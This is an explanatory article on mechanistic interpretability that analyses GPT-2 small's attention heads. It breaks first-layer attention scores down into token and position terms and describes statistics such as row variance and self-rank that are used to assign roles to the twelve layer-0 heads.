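# Labelling attention heads by the token relations they implement in small language models

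## Attention heads and what it means to give one a role

An attention head is a repeated component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a head computes how much information to take from that token and each earlier one, then adds the combined information to the network's representation of the current token. Training adjusts a head's weights from random starting values, and nobody assigns the head a task beforehand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have still found many heads whose behaviour fits a short description, called the head's role, such as "finds earlier copies of this word" or "finds the start of a split word".

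Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI published in 2019. It has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very few by 2026 standards. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number, counting both from zero, so L0H9 is the tenth head of the first layer.

### How a head computes its output

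A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a transformer processes it. The *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of 1,024 tokens. A frequent word is usually a single token that includes the preceding space, as in " Jackson". The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which GPT-2 receives as "Liber" and "tarian".

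GPT-2 small holds a learned vector of 768 numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and another for each of the 1,024 positions. It adds the two:

xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i, and pᵢ is the vector for the position itself. Their sum is the first state of the residual stream, the vector the model keeps at each position, which every later component reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from the 12 heads and then from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary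 token, called the token's logit, and the model computes the probability of each possible next token from these logits.

A step called LayerNorm transforms each residual stream vector before it reaches the attention heads. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each of the 768 entries by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The division complicates analysis because the divisor depends on the whole vector. The other steps amount to a fixed linear map plus a constant, and one can fold them into the matrices that follow.

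zᵢ is the normalised vector at position i. Each head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q, K and V each reduce 768 numbers to 64, and O expands 64 back to 768. This description omits GPT-2's bias terms. The computation at position i is as follows.

1. The head computes a query, zᵢQ, at the current position and a key, zⱼK, at every position j. The dot product of query and key is the attention score sᵢⱼ.
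2. The causal mask removes every score with j greater than i. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next token, and without the mask it could read the answer off the input.
3. The head divides the remaining scores by 8, the square root of 64, and applies softmax: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one.
4. The head computes a value, zⱼV, at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

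Suppose three keys have scores of 24, 16 and 8 in a head of dimension 64. Dividing the scores by 8, the square root of the dimension, and applying softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the weights, so only the differences between scores for the same query matter. A score of 20 may be high for one query token and ordinary for another. There is no clearly right way to put the scores of different queries on one scale, which Elhage and colleagues list among the method's unsolved difficulties.

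Verbs such as "attend", "read" and "write" are the field's shorthand for these multiplications and imply no intention.

### Two matrices, two halves of a role

The four matrices always occur in pairs. Multiplying out the score gives

sᵢⱼ = (zᵢQ)(zⱼK)ᵀ = zᵢ(QKᵀ)zⱼᵀ

so Q and K affect the model only through their product, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. V and O likewise act only through the product VO. By convention this is the OV matrix, and it determines what the head writes. Both are 768 by 768, but because each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, neither can respond to more than 64 independent directions in its input.

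The calculation of a head's attention weights can be separated from the calculation of its output. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model is run once to record every attention weight, then again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of its input, apart from the LayerNorm division, and the QK matrices are not used. A head's contribution can also be written down without reference to the other heads in its layer. Programmers usually join the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply by one large matrix, but multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results gives the same answer.

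The two matrices are easier to interpret when multiplied by the token embeddings. If E is the matrix of all 50,257 token embeddings, the product E(QKᵀ)Eᵀ is a table with a row for every possible query token and a column for every possible key token. Each entry is a token-token score, the part of the attention score that depends only on the two tokens. The corresponding table for VO is E(VO)U, where U is the unembedding matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this path the full OV circuit. The table's rows are tokens the head might attend to, and its entries give the amount by which attending to that token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

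Suppose a model has received "Please keep this in" and must predict " mind". A head's QK matrix might make it attend from " in" back to " keep", and its OV matrix might then raise the logit of " mind". "Attends from a preposition to an earlier verb" and "raises the last word of an idiom" could both be fair labels for this head, but neither implies the other. For example, a second head with the same QK matrix might raise the logit of " keep" instead.

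Elhage and colleagues found that this division causes errors in very small models. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK table relates " keep" to the preposition and the OV table relates " keep" to the final word, but nothing in the head relates the preposition to the final word. The researchers saw such errors often, which is fairly direct evidence that the division is a fact about the network as well as a convenience for the analyst.

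Some published labels for GPT-2 small describe where a head attends, and others describe its effect on the output. Kamoda and colleagues computed which key tokens score highest in L0H7 when the query is " Jackson", and the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". They labelled L0H7 as a head that attends to the missing part of a name or word, which doesn't specify what the head writes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) names L10H7 for its effect on the output, which is to lower the logit of a token that the model was already predicting. The field's vocabulary can obscure this difference. Elhage and colleagues use "copying" for a head that raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. L0H1's attention scores peak when the query and key are the same token, but this doesn't establish that it is a copying head, because its OV matrix may do something else.

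### Where head labels came from

The first labels came from observing attention on real sentences, mostly in models built differently from GPT-2. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, which also has 144 heads but reads a passage in both directions and learns by filling in blanked-out words. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier that, for a given word, predicts the other word receiving the most attention. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences with hand-annotated grammar and compared the results with a baseline that always guessed the word at a fixed distance.

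Some heads did much better than the baseline on particular relations. Head 8-10, in the paper's numbering, linked direct objects to verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the baseline. Head 8-11 linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7%. The raw percentages can mislead. The best head for noun compounds scored 70.4%, but always guessing the next word scored 70.2%. No head parsed whole sentences. Over all relations, the best one reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for the baseline.

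Clark and colleagues also noticed that in head 8-10, words that are not nouns, and so fall outside the head's supposed role, mostly attended to a separator marker at the end of a passage. They interpreted this as a way of doing nothing. A role may therefore describe a head well on the minority of tokens to which it applies.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, labelled heads in translation models and set a threshold for most of the labels. A head counted as positional if its largest weight fell on one relative position, in practice the word before or the word after, at least 90% of the time. It counted as syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best positional guess. They also found one head in the first layer of every model that attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When they pruned the models,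 they removed most heads with little loss in translation quality, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.

The labels in both 2019 studies describe the attention weights that certain texts produced, but high attention does not prove that the model's answer depended on the token attended to. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount how other researchers showed that very different attention weights could yield the same predictions, and how the field moved towards removing heads and measuring how much worse the model performs.

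In 2021, Elhage and colleagues credited the earlier head studies but wanted to explain the mechanism from input to output, so they analysed the weights directly instead. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, multiplying out the QK and OV matrices into tables over token pairs and searching for the largest entries. The later weight-based labels for GPT-2 build directly on this method, including those of Kamoda and colleagues and those in *simply reverse engineering*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that works through all 12 first-layer heads of GPT-2 small by hand.

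### Two meanings of "semantic role"

Linguists have used the term "semantic role" for much longer, but they use it to mean the part a phrase plays in the event that the verb describes. In "The courier opened the door with a key", the courier is the Agent, the door is the Theme and the key is the Instrument.

In the study of attention heads, the role belongs to the head. It is semantic to the extent that the relation the head picks out depends on which tokens are involved and what they mean, rather than on how far apart they are. Such relations can link two occurrences of a surname, two halves of a split word, or two terms from the same sport, none of which are on the linguist's list of semantic roles. The two senses of "semantic role" can overlap in a particular head. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, mentions reports of heads that encode frame-semantic relations,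 which are relations between a word for an event and the words for its participants.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for semantic roles inside four models of up to about a billion parameters, using pairs of prompts such as "delivered the package to the" and "delivered the package with the". They tested eight roles, including Instrument but not Agent or Theme. For each of the four roles they report in most detail, 20 heads and MLPs accounted for roughly 90% of the measured influence within that role's circuit.

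### Why the work uses small models

One reason is that a person can compute the whole table and look through it. For GPT-2 small, a single head's QK table has about 2.5 billion entries, which take up some 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Because of the head's bottleneck of 64, two 50,257-by-64 matrices contain the same information, and any row can be computed from them when needed. A bigger model with the same vocabulary has a table of the same size for each head, but many more heads. The LessWrong author could go through layer 0 of GPT-2 small one head at a time only because it has just 12 heads.

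The other reason is that the first layer's input is simple. Before the first attention block, no information has passed between positions, so each vector a head receives depends only on one token and its position. There are about 51 million possible combinations, or 50,257 if position can be ignored. In later layers, the vector may depend on everything earlier in the text, so the possible inputs can't be listed this way. The first layer also makes up a larger share of a small model. It contains a twelfth of the heads in GPT-2 small, but is only one of 96 layers in GPT-3.

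GPT-2 also has design features that suit this analysis and that newer models have dropped. Kamoda and colleagues point out that their method relies on position vectors added at the input, whereas many later models build position into the attention computation. Part of their analysis also depends on bias terms, which Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about GPT-2, and about other transformers only by analogy. Even in GPT-2's first layer, the head receives the sum of the token vector and the position vector, so a high score between " Jackson" and " Michael" in a real sentence could reflect the two names or merely their being next to each other.

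## Separating token effects from position effects in the first layer

Expanding the attention score algebraically shows how much of it comes from the two tokens and how much from their positions. In GPT-2's first layer this expansion is exact, because the input is a token vector plus a position vector. Kamoda and colleagues derive six terms, only one of which is the token-token score.

### Deriving the six terms

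LayerNorm turns the input xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ into

(xᵢ / σᵢ) C diag(γ) + β

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the 768 entries of xᵢ, C is a fixed matrix that subtracts their mean, γ holds the learned factors and β the learned offsets. To form the query, the head multiplies this vector by Q and adds a learned query bias. C, diag(γ) and Q are all constant after training, so one can multiply them together once and call the result Q. Similarly, β times the original Q is a constant vector, which one can add to the query bias. With the same changes on the key side, the head computes

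query: (xᵢ / σᵢ) Q + b_Q
key: (xⱼ / σⱼ) K + b_K

This folding doesn't change the model's output. Many of these studies use TransformerLens, a software library that used to fold the weights automatically when loading a model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that version 4.0 removed that default in September 2026, so anyone repeating the older analyses has to check whether their weights are folded.

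In the dot product of the two, the part that involves b_K is the query multiplied by b_K, which depends on i but not on j. It therefore cancels in the softmax, and the key bias has no effect on attention anywhere in GPT-2. The remaining score is

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢ / σᵢ) W (xⱼ / σⱼ)ᵀ + b (xⱼ / σⱼ)ᵀ

where W is the folded QK matrix and b is b_Q multiplied by Kᵀ. The first part compares the query with the key. The second is a bonus or penalty that a key receives whatever the query is. Replacing each x by e + p splits the first part into four terms and the second into two.

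| Query side | Key side | Term |
|---|---|---|
| token | token | eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ |
| token | position | eᵢ W pⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ |
| position | token | pᵢ W eⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ |
| position | position | pᵢ W pⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ |
| bias | token | b eⱼᵀ / σⱼ |
| bias | position | b pⱼᵀ / σⱼ |

The first row is the token-token score, now with LayerNorm's divisors.

The LessWrong post on layer 0 reaches an equivalent list by expanding the product of query and key. It writes the query as a sum of four parts: the token, the position, the LayerNorm offset and the query bias. The key has four matching parts, which makes 16 products. Eight involve one of the key's two constant parts, so they are the same for every key and do not affect the attention weights. The other eight pair each part of the query with the key's token or position. Kamoda and colleagues add the query's two constant parts together, which merges four of these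 products into two and leaves six.

When the two constants are kept separate, their position terms look alike in most heads, and the terms' deviations from a straight line partly cancel out. But in L0H9 and L0H11, the position terms have clearly different slopes.

### LayerNorm's variance factor

The divisor σⱼ remains after folding, and it depends jointly on the token and its position. A pair of tokens therefore doesn't strictly have a single token-token score, because the score changes slightly with their positions. Kamoda and colleagues keep σ exact. When they plot a position term, they compute σ at each position for every token in the vocabulary and draw curves for the mean, the largest and the smallest value.

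The LessWrong post uses averages instead. If token vectors and position vectors are nearly uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is close to the sum of their variances. One can then give each token a fixed divisor, computed from its own variance plus the average position variance, and do the same for each position using the average token variance. This yields one token-token table that applies at all positions.

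The assumption behind this separation holds well for GPT-2 small. Kamoda and colleagues found that the average absolute covariance between token and position embeddings was 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) reports cosine similarities below 0.15 at every position. The LessWrong post reports that the 50 or so residual stream entries that carry the most position information lie almost entirely in directions that the token embeddings hardly use.

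The averaging still causes errors. In the post's example, the approximate scores were consistently 0.5 to 1 below the true ones. The example includes the tokens " 19" and " century", whose variances are below average, so the average divisor was too large for them. The 0.5 shared by all keys cancels in the softmax. The remaining difference between keys is at most 0.5, which, after division by 8, changes the ratio of two attention weights by about 6% at most.

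Other tokens can produce larger errors than the one in this example. Gibson found that the length of the combined vector varies by about 20% in either direction from token to token at a fixed position. For a position term of 15, this could mean an error of roughly 3.

Gibson's own approximation reduces the problem by measuring position relative to the query. It first treats each key token as if it were at the query's position, which gives an almost exact divisor for nearby keys. It then adds a correction for the difference between the key's and query's position vectors, using a cruder divisor. This difference is small for nearby keys, so the cruder divisor causes little error there, and most first-layer heads give most of their attention to the previous 50 tokens. Gibson compared the approximate and true attention patterns of six heads on 100 random web texts. Typically, about 5% of the attention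 fell on different positions.

The averaging mostly preserves conclusions about a single term, such as which key tokens score highest for " Jackson", whether a head's score rises towards the query, and which heads have the steepest rise. Comparisons between terms, such as whether a good token match makes up for a long distance, are only approximate. They are least accurate for tokens whose variance is far from the average, which are often rare. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding. Almost none of this holds at the first position in the text, for reasons given below.

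### How GPT-2 favours nearby tokens

The bias-position term has the simplest shape. Kamoda and colleagues found that it rises almost linearly across the 1,024-token window in L0H1 and L0H7. The LessWrong author found much the same in every first-layer head except L0H5. Because the causal mask hides later positions, a term that rises with position always favours the most recent tokens.

It may seem odd that a term based on absolute position can express a preference about distance. Suppose the term equals mj, where j is the key's position and m is a constant. This can be rewritten as

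mj = mi − m(i − j)

The first part, mi, is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The second part lowers the score by m, the head's position slope, for each position between the key and the query.

Some later models have this penalty built in. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) describes ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which lowers each score by a multiple of the distance, fixed for each head before training. GPT-2 has no such built-in rule, but it learned something close to it during training. L0H3 and L0H7 have the steepest slopes, followed by L0H4. All three attend to the beginning of a split word or name, which is usually the token just before.

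The position-position term is wavy, and the LessWrong author traced the waves to the position embeddings. Of the 60 or so residual stream entries that carry most of the position information, some change linearly along the window, while others rise and fall with a period of about half the window's length. The term also tends to rise near the query, but it has other peaks further back. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two position terms and applied softmax, the distant peaks almost disappeared and most of the weight fell on nearby tokens.

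The two terms that mix token and position matter less. In most heads, changing the query token doesn't change the shape of the position preference and at most makes its slope somewhat steeper or shallower. The query's position has a small effect on which tokens a head prefers. When the query is early in the window, most heads lean towards common tokens, and when it is late, they lean towards rare ones. The LessWrong author could only guess that this reflects the training data.

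Kamoda and colleagues also measured how much each term affects the attention weights on real text. They subtracted one term at a time from the scores, recomputed the weights and measured how much they changed. The token-token, position-position, bias-position and bias-token terms contributed a lot, while the two mixed terms contributed relatively little.

L0H5 is the only one of the 12 heads whose bias-position term peaks at the first position instead of rising towards the query. Like L0H1, it attends to copies of the current token, but it attends most to those near the start of the text, whereas L0H1 attends most to the latest ones.

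### How far a better match can reach

Attention weights depend on the sum of the six terms, so a head may attend to a distant token if the token match is good enough. The position slope gives how much the token-match score must increase to offset each additional token of distance.

Take L0H0 with the query at position 500. According to the LessWrong post, its bias-position term is over 20 points higher at position 500 than at position 150. Treating the rise as exactly 20 and the line as straight, the slope is

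20 / (500 − 150) ≈ 0.057 per position

If one key token scores 3 points more than another with this query, it receives more attention as long as it is no more than about 52 positions (3 / 0.057) further back than the other. The true limit is slightly shorter because the rise is somewhat more than 20.

For the same query, the position-position term has a peak around position 150 that is about 3 points higher than its value just before the query. This reduces the disadvantage of position 150 from about 20 points to 17.

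These scores are divided by 8 before the softmax, which reduces their effect on the attention weights. Softmax turns sums into products, so each term multiplies the weight by its own factor. A gap of 20 points becomes a factor of e^(20/8), or about 12. With identical tokens, a key at position 500 would get about 12 times the weight of one at position 150, or about 8 times with the wave included. With the bias-position term alone, the weight halves about every 97 positions further back. A token advantage of 3 multiplies the weight by only about 1.45. L0H0 therefore spreads its attention over a long stretch of text, with moderately more weight on recent and well-matched tokens.

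Gibson reached a similar description of L0H0 with a different method. He applied softmax to only the position part of the score, for the query " the" at position 500. Some first-layer heads concentrate on the nearest tokens, some spread their attention almost evenly, and the others show a slow decline. L0H0 is one of six heads he selected from the last group.

The exchange rate also explains why a head with a rising slope gives its largest weight to the current token when no earlier token has a large enough token advantage. The current token is itself a key, at distance zero, so an earlier token can outscore it only if its token advantage is greater than the slope multiplied by the distance. In heads such as L0H3 and L0H7, the required advantage grows quickly with distance, so only tokens a few positions back have much chance of outscoring the current one.

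Distance matters much less in L0H1. Its token-token scores range from about −47 to 127 in Kamoda and colleagues' sample, while its position-position scores span only about 40 points. An exact copy of the current token can score highest from almost anywhere in the window, and position mainly affects which copy scores highest when there are several. Kamoda and colleagues also tried to predict average attention on web text from the two position terms alone, using a query at position 500. The prediction was close for L0H7 but poor for L0H1, where the token-token term dominates.

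### Why the token-token score is not the whole token preference

The bias-token term also depends on the key token, so it counts as a token effect. The LessWrong author found that in L0H7 this term more than cancels high average token-token scores, leaving tokens with high averages at a disadvantage. For example, the token " in" has an average token-token score of 15.2 over all possible query tokens, which would suggest a strong general preference for " in" if the bias-token term were ignored. In L0H0, L0H2, L0H8 and L0H11, the bias-token term roughly offsets the average.

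Every token embedding equals the average embedding of the vocabulary plus a remainder specific to that token. On the query side, the average is present whatever the query token is, so it acts like a bias. The model's behaviour depends only on the sum of this hidden bias and the explicit one, so the way training split that sum has no significance and the two should be considered together. Subtracting each key token's average over query tokens from the token-token table leaves the part that depends on the pair.

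In L0H7, the explicit bias term favours rare tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.68 between a token's frequency and its bias-token score. They suggest that the term may reflect how informative a token is, with frequency as a rough proxy. The correlation for L0H1 was only −0.31.

### The first position

The position embedding for the start of the text has a far larger variance than the others, which are nearly all alike. (The last one, position 1,023, is unusually small. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 never properly trained it, because there is no next token to predict at the end of a full window.)

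A large variance means a large σ, which shrinks every term for that key towards zero. In the heads that Kamoda and colleagues describe, the position score at the start is negative before the division, so dividing by a large σ raises it well above what the slope would predict. They compare this to an "if-then" rule that raises a key's score if it is the first token. In a long text the effect may not matter, because the slope gives recent tokens even higher scores. With the query at position 500, the peak at the start had practically vanished after softmax in the heads they plotted.

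The division also shrinks the first token's contribution. If " Michael" is the first token in the text, its token-token score with a later " Jackson" is closer to zero than the table implies. Anyone testing a head on short prompts should therefore avoid putting the word of interest first.

Later layers of GPT-2 give much more attention to the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it largely to the same product of query bias and key. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. From the fourth layer to the eleventh, tokens in the second half of a passage gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first position. Setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 25%, and replacing the first position vector with the second reduced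 it to under 2%. Erasing the identity of the first token made almost no difference.

A head may put more than half its attention on a token for reasons unrelated to what the token is. Someone labelling heads from attention maps alone could easily conclude that the head responds to the particular word that opens the text.

### Models with other position schemes

Instead of adding a position vector at the input, most recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. In O'Desky's formulation, the learned absolute positions of GPT-2 leave the QK matrix the same at every distance, while a rotary head in effect has a different QK matrix for each distance. In the first layer of a rotary model with no biases, all six terms collapse into one:

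sᵢⱼ = eᵢ Q R⁽ⁱ⁻ʲ⁾ Kᵀ eⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ

where R is the rotation for one step. A window of 1,024 tokens would give each head 1,024 token-token tables. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows how to keep one QK matrix for such models, including Gemma 2, by applying the rotations to the input vectors instead. This is convenient for computation, but the transformed inputs still depend on position.

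This could seriously affect labelling. Gibson points out that a rotary head might attend more to one token than another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones, or attend to copies of the current token at some positions and do something unrelated at others. A preliminary look at Pythia, a family of open rotary models, did not rule this out. A label such as "finds earlier copies of this word" is accurate only if the head does the same thing at every distance. GPT-2's design comes close to guaranteeing this in the first layer, but a rotary design does not.

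*LLM Biases* (2026) analyses the rotary score and finds that the favoured position depends on the content of the query and the key as well as on distance. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that attention to nearby tokens may be unsurprising in rotary models, because the designers fix the rotations before training. That is true of ALiBi but less clearly so of rotary embeddings, given this dependence on content.

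This analysis is simpler in one respect for rotary models. They add no position vector to the input, so σ in the first layer depends only on the token and needs no averaging. The same is true of ALiBi models, where token and position effects are also easier to separate than in GPT-2 because the position slope is a known constant.

If a model has absolute positions but no query bias and no LayerNorm offset, the last two rows of the table disappear and four terms remain. In GPT-2 those two rows supply most of the position slope, but a model can get a slope in other ways. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) trains small networks to match one-dimensional pictures of two objects with captions stating which is on the left, and applies the same expansion to a one-layer version without LayerNorm. The bias terms contributed little,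 and the slope came from the token-position term, which made one head favour the right-hand object, whichever object that was. Removing this term reduced the network's ability to tell left from right nearly to chance.

The query that matters in their network always comes from the same special token, which collects information about the whole picture. Its embedding is therefore constant and can act as a bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that in language models, any component of the residual stream that stays constant across inputs could similarly replace a missing query bias. They note that many models without query biases still have attention sinks. In such a model, an analyst would first have to find the constant component, because it would be hidden in the terms that appear to compare the query with the key.

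## Reading the token-token scores with variance, rank and correlation

Even without the position terms, each first-layer head of GPT-2 small has about 2.5 billion token-token scores, far too many to read. The LessWrong post on layer 0 sorts them to put the most informative first, and compares whole heads with a few statistics. From these, it assigns each of the 12 heads a role, or at least a guess at one, that describes only where the head attends.

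### Sorting the table

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the token-token score S(a, b) for every query token a and every key token b.
2. Centre the table by subtracting each row's average and each column's average, then adding back the overall average.
3. Compute the variance of each row and sort the query tokens from highest to lowest.
4. For the query tokens at the top, sort the keys by score and read the highest.
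5. Repeat the reading in the other direction: fix a key token and list the query tokens that score highest with it.

Subtracting a row's average doesn't affect attention, because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount. Without subtracting the column averages, a key with a high average, such as " in" in L0H7, can top the lists of many unrelated queries.

Centring takes little computation. Each score is the dot product of a query vector q(a) and a key vector k(b), both 64 numbers long. If q̄ and k̄ are the averages of these vectors over the vocabulary, the centred score is

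(q(a) − q̄) · (k(b) − k̄)

so one can subtract the two average vectors before multiplying anything out.

A picture of the unsorted table would miss most of what a head does. The LessWrong author drew the table for L0H3 using every 30th row and column. The picture showed little besides a diagonal line, which means that many tokens score highly with copies of themselves. This sampling keeps one in 30 of the diagonal cells but only one in 900 of all cells, so it almost certainly omits any particular pair of different tokens. The sorted lists showed that L0H3 mainly links the later part of a split word to its beginning.

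Kamoda and colleagues drew similar pictures for random samples of tokens and divided the 12 heads into those with a diagonal and those without. L0H1 has a clear diagonal, while L0H7 has scores from about −35 to 31 with no visible pattern. They reasoned that a head with a clear diagonal is less likely to complete split words, since completing "sapiens" means attending from "iens" to " sap" rather than to another "iens". L0H3 is a partial exception because it has a visible diagonal and its lists also show word completion.

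In their examples, the highest-scoring key in L0H7 for the query "iens" is " sap", the second is "Al" and the fifth is " al", which form "sapiens", "Aliens" and "aliens" with the query. In L0H4, " sap" is also first for this query, and " Sap" is third. For the query "tarian", the top two keys in L0H4 are "Liber" and " Liber".

Reading from key to query is harder to justify because scores for different queries are not on the same scale. The top query for a key may still attend to it weakly if other keys score higher for that query. The LessWrong post uses this direction anyway because it gave much clearer lists for some heads. A word such as "goalkeeper" might clarify the meaning of hundreds of ambiguous words later in a text, while only a few words could clarify any one of them. The pattern is then easier to see by starting from "goalkeeper".

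### Definitions of the three statistics

The row variance of a query token a is

V(a) = (1/N) Σ_b [S(a, b) − S̄(a)]²

where N is 50,257 and S̄(a) is the average score in row a. A high row variance means that the head's attention depends strongly on which keys are present when a is the query. Suppose the variance is 64, which makes the standard deviation 8. After the division by 8 that precedes softmax, a key one standard deviation above the average gets e, or about 2.7, times the weight of an average key.

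Row variance doesn't show which keys stand out, and a few isolated peaks have little effect on it. Ten keys that score 30 points above all the others would add only about 0.18 to the variance (10 × 30² / 50,257), although each would get over 40 times the weight of an ordinary key. Isolated peaks are probably uncommon, because the whole row depends on the same 64 numbers in the query vector, and a long query vector that gives some keys high scores will usually spread out the rest too. The LessWrong author expected other sensible measures, such as a vector's length, to pick out much the same tokens.

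Self-rank is the place of the query token itself when the keys are in order of score:

R(a) = 1 + the number of keys b for which S(a, b) > S(a, a)

Averaging R(a) over the vocabulary gives one number per head. If a token's own score were no different from the others, every rank would be equally likely and the average would be (1 + 50,257) / 2 = 25,129. A head that finds earlier copies of the current token should have an average close to 1.

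However, an average self-rank near 25,129 doesn't show that a head ignores copies. The average would be the same if half of all tokens ranked first in their own rows and the other half ranked last. Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores. A token has the same self-rank whether it outscores every other key by 0.1 or by 100, but only the larger gap would concentrate attention on copies.

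The similarity correlation covers other pairs as well. Let c(a, b) be the cosine similarity of the two token embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Over all pairs of tokens, the correlation is

r = Σ [S(a, b) − S̄][c(a, b) − c̄] / √( Σ [S(a, b) − S̄]² × Σ [c(a, b) − c̄]² )

where S̄ and c̄ are the averages over the whole table. A value near 1 means that the score rises steadily with similarity, and a value near −1 means that it falls steadily.

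This statistic misses relations between tokens whose embeddings are not alike. " sap" and "iens" need not be similar for one to complete the other, so a head could complete words reliably and still have a correlation near zero. The statistic also doesn't capture direction. Cosine similarity is the same for (a, b) as for (b, a), so swapping S(a, b) and S(b, a) for every pair would leave r unchanged. Direction is essential for a head that completes words, because "iens" comes after " sap" and only the later token can attend to the earlier one.

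Calculating row variance and similarity correlation does not require the full table. Row variance, for example, requires only the query vector and the 64-by-64 covariance matrix of the key vectors. Self-rank, however, requires comparing every score in a row with the token's own.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "red", "blue", "dog" and "cat", and the query is "red". One head attends to repeats, and another attends to related words but not to repeats. The scores for both heads are invented.

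| | red | blue | dog | cat | Row variance | Self-rank | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with "red" | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Scores of the repeat-finding head | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 14.25 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Scores of the repeat-avoiding head | −4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 12.5 | 4 | −0.16 |

The repeat-finding head's average score is 3.5. The squared differences from it are 30.25, 2.25, 12.25 and 12.25, so the variance is their average, 14.25. "red" has the highest score, so its self-rank is 1. The scores fall as similarity falls, with a correlation of 0.97.

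The repeat-avoiding head has nearly the same row variance, 12.5, so variance alone hardly distinguishes the two heads. Self-rank does, because the repeat-avoiding head ranks "red" last. The correlation is harder to interpret. The average similarity is 0.45, and "red" is 0.55 above it while its score is 5 below the average score, which contributes −2.75 to the numerator. "blue" is 0.35 above the average similarity and 5 above the average score, which contributes +1.75. The animals have the average score and contribute nothing. The sum is −1, and dividing it by about 6.44 gives a correlation of −0.16.

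This head's attention depends strongly on meaning, but the correlation is weak because the score rises with similarity up to "blue" and then falls. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so the rise and the fall largely cancel. Without the query token itself, the correlation is exactly 1 for both heads.

The second layer of GPT-2 small has a real head much like this one. *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes L1H5, in which "red" attends to "green" and "blue", and "cat" attends to "dog", but tokens do not attend to themselves.

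### The 12 heads of the first layer

The LessWrong author divided the heads into four groups:

| Group | Heads | Keys with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completing split words | L0H3, L0H4, L0H6, L0H7 | Possible beginnings of the word or name that the query token belongs to |
| Same token | L0H1, L0H5, L0H10 | The query token itself and very similar tokens |
| Clarifying context | L0H0, L0H2, L0H8, perhaps L0H11 | Words from a topic in which the query token often occurs |
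| Scope | L0H9 | Words from the same broad category as the query token, but not close to it |

In the word-completing group, the lists for L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 contain the part of a word or name that best identifies it. The author called this completing a "semantic unit" because the unit can be longer than one word. The lists overlap, though each head covers some parts of the vocabulary better than others. The heads' steep position slopes support the label.

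The label for L0H6 is less certain. The head's clearest lists involve names that don't follow English spelling, such as "Westeros" and "Thanos", and pieces of computer code. It also finds possible beginnings for ordinary English words, but much less precisely. The author guessed that it handles what the other three heads can't, perhaps including misspellings, and noted that its shallower position slope would suit code, where an opening bracket can be far from the closing one. These explanations came after the pattern was found, and the token-token table can't test them.

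Both self-rank and similarity correlation set the same-token heads apart from the others. In L0H1 and L0H5, the token-token scores outweigh the position terms, so only tokens nearly identical to the query get much attention. If the query token has no earlier copy, it attends to itself. Scores vary less in L0H10, so similar but different tokens get more of its attention. For personal pronouns, the highest-scoring keys in L0H10 are words the pronoun could refer to rather than other copies of the pronoun.

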